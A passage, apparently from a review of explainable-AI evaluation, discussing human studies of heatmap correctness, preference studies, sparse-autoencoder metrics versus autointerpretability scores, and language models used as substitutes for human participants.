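Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold, since accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. But accuracy at 70% overlap was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall further. A steady fall of about seven points per step, stopping at chance, would fit the averages just as well.

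The experiment shows that an explanation's correctness can matter a lot when people can't work out the answer from common sense. It also helps explain why comparisons of real methods find so little difference between them. A drop of 15 points in overlap produced an effect too small to confirm with about 50 people per group, and the methods in a typical comparison may differ by less than that. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule.

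Participants also rated the explanations. With perfect heatmaps, higher ratings were weakly to moderately correlated with better predictions (0.28 to 0.43). With imperfect heatmaps, most of the correlations were close to zero. Even at 55% overlap, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. The ratings were therefore least informative in the groups that saw bad explanations, which limits their use for detecting such explanations.

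### Asking people which explanation they like

Preference studies are simpler still. For *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed online workers an input, the network's label and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 answers from 455 people about images, text, sound and heart recordings. For images, the explanations were either similar training pictures or the output of one of five methods that mark parts of the image, including LIME, a gradient map and a relative of Grad-CAM. People chose the similar pictures in 89.6% of the image comparisons that included them.

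This preference is very clear, but it doesn't measure what people learned. People can find pictures of other ships a more satisfying explanation of the label "ship" than a heatmap, even if they still can't predict when the network will fail. The image questions also used the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, where a heatmap can show little detail but ships are easy to compare.

In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, showing people similar pictures as explanations helped most with everyday ImageNet pictures but made people less accurate with dog breeds. Choosing explanations by popularity would therefore have helped users only with the everyday pictures.

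### Automatic scores for concepts

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by automatic measures of the autoencoder itself. In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues examined six of these measures, including how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, how many features are active at once, how much the feature vectors overlap, and how alike the pictures that activate a feature are (the monosemanticity score). They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision networks and three image collections, for a total of 27 combinations.

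They compared the six numbers with an autointerpretability score, a measure that other researchers had developed for language models. It is based on the idea that a good description of a feature should allow someone to predict where the feature will be active. The version for images has four steps:

1. Software cuts each picture into a grid of 4 by 4 cells, and a captioning model describes every cell in words.
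2. A language model reads the captions for five pictures that strongly activate the feature, along with the activation in each cell, and writes a one-sentence description of the feature.
3. The language model then reads the captions for ten other pictures, five of which strongly activate the feature, and predicts the activation in each cell from its own description.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

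For one feature, the model's description was "green vegetation", and its predictions for 160 new cells had a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. Average correlations over many features were much lower, between 0.02 and 0.43 for the 27 combinations.

None of the six standard numbers correlated strongly with this score. For example, the combination with the highest autointerpretability score (0.43) had the second-lowest monosemanticity score. The choice between these two scores can even change whether an autoencoder seems worth using. In the last layer of one network, the autoencoder's features had a higher autointerpretability score than the network's own channels (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060).

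The standard numbers mostly didn't correlate with one another either. Only three pairs correlated strongly, two of them in an unexpected direction. For instance, autoencoders with fewer active features had more overlap between their feature vectors, although the theory behind them calls for few active features and little overlap. This result mostly compares three designs, because each design kept a nearly fixed share of its features active (about 50%, 20% and 0.8%).

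Chiaburu and colleagues checked the new score against people by giving them a simplified version of the same task. Sixteen people described two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted where they would be active. Across 14 pictures, the language model tended to do well on the same pictures as people did (correlation 0.62, confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Two features are too few to show that the score would rank features as people would, let alone whole autoencoders. The language model also did better than people on both features (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, 0.88 against 0.63 for water), so a high score may overstate what a person could work out. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is unclear, since a vague caption can also spoil the prediction.

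### Language models as participants

A language model can also replace the human participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five earlier experiments with people to 14 multimodal models, which accept both text and images. They wanted to know whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people did, even if the models' average results were too high or too low.

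Biased averages can still give the right order. Call a model's average minus the human average its error. The order of explanations A and B is certain to survive if

|error(A) − error(B)| < |human average(A) − human average(B)|

In one of the five studies, people got 63.6% of the questions right after seeing counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. If a model scores 20 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 21 too high with causal ones, its averages are 83.6% and 82.4%, and the order is right. If its errors are 20 and 23 points, the averages are 83.6% and 84.4%, and the order is wrong. The order is always right when the two errors differ by less than the gap, but it can also be right when they differ by more. For example, errors of 30 and 20 points widen the gap without reversing the order.

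None of the five studies asked people to interpret the classification of an image:

| Task in the human study | Material given to the models | Average rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a classifier | patient records | 0.57 |
| Learn a rule | lists of numbers | 0.71 |
| Decide when to rely on an AI | census records | 0.67 |
| Act on advice after a loan rejection | loan applications | 0.51 |
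| Decide whether to see a film | recommendations in words | 0.76 |

The models received feature scores as numbers in text, and the only picture was a chart of the patient data in the first study. The results therefore don't show whether a model would react to a heatmap on a photograph as a person does.

The correlation averaged 0.65 over the five tasks, with 0.88 for the best model and 0.31 for the worst. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because three of the studies compared only three conditions. Three conditions can be ranked in six orders, and half of those have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the human order, so a model that ranked them at random would reach 0.5 half the time. The loan study tested whether models, like people, were less willing to follow advice that required larger changes, so it didn't rank explanation methods.

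More samples from the same model wouldn't remove its bias. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 runs were enough to recover 93% of a model's own comparisons, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. With images, a likely source of bias is the difference in knowledge between models and people. A model that is good at identifying dog breeds might catch the classifier's mistakes using the same similar pictures that misled laypeople. Its results would then favor an explanation that makes people worse at the task. A related problem occurred in a text version of the reliance task, which Kenny and colleagues left out of their main results. The models did so well unaided that explanations had little room to help.

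They also found that the models reproduced large differences between explanations more often than small ones, but a modest experiment with people would detect large differences anyway. Grad-CAM's lead over LIME in the experiment by Kares and colleagues was 3.2 points, so a model would be certain to rank the two correctly only if its errors for the two kinds of map differed by less than 3.2 points. Paying all 175 people who completed that experiment cost £1,050.
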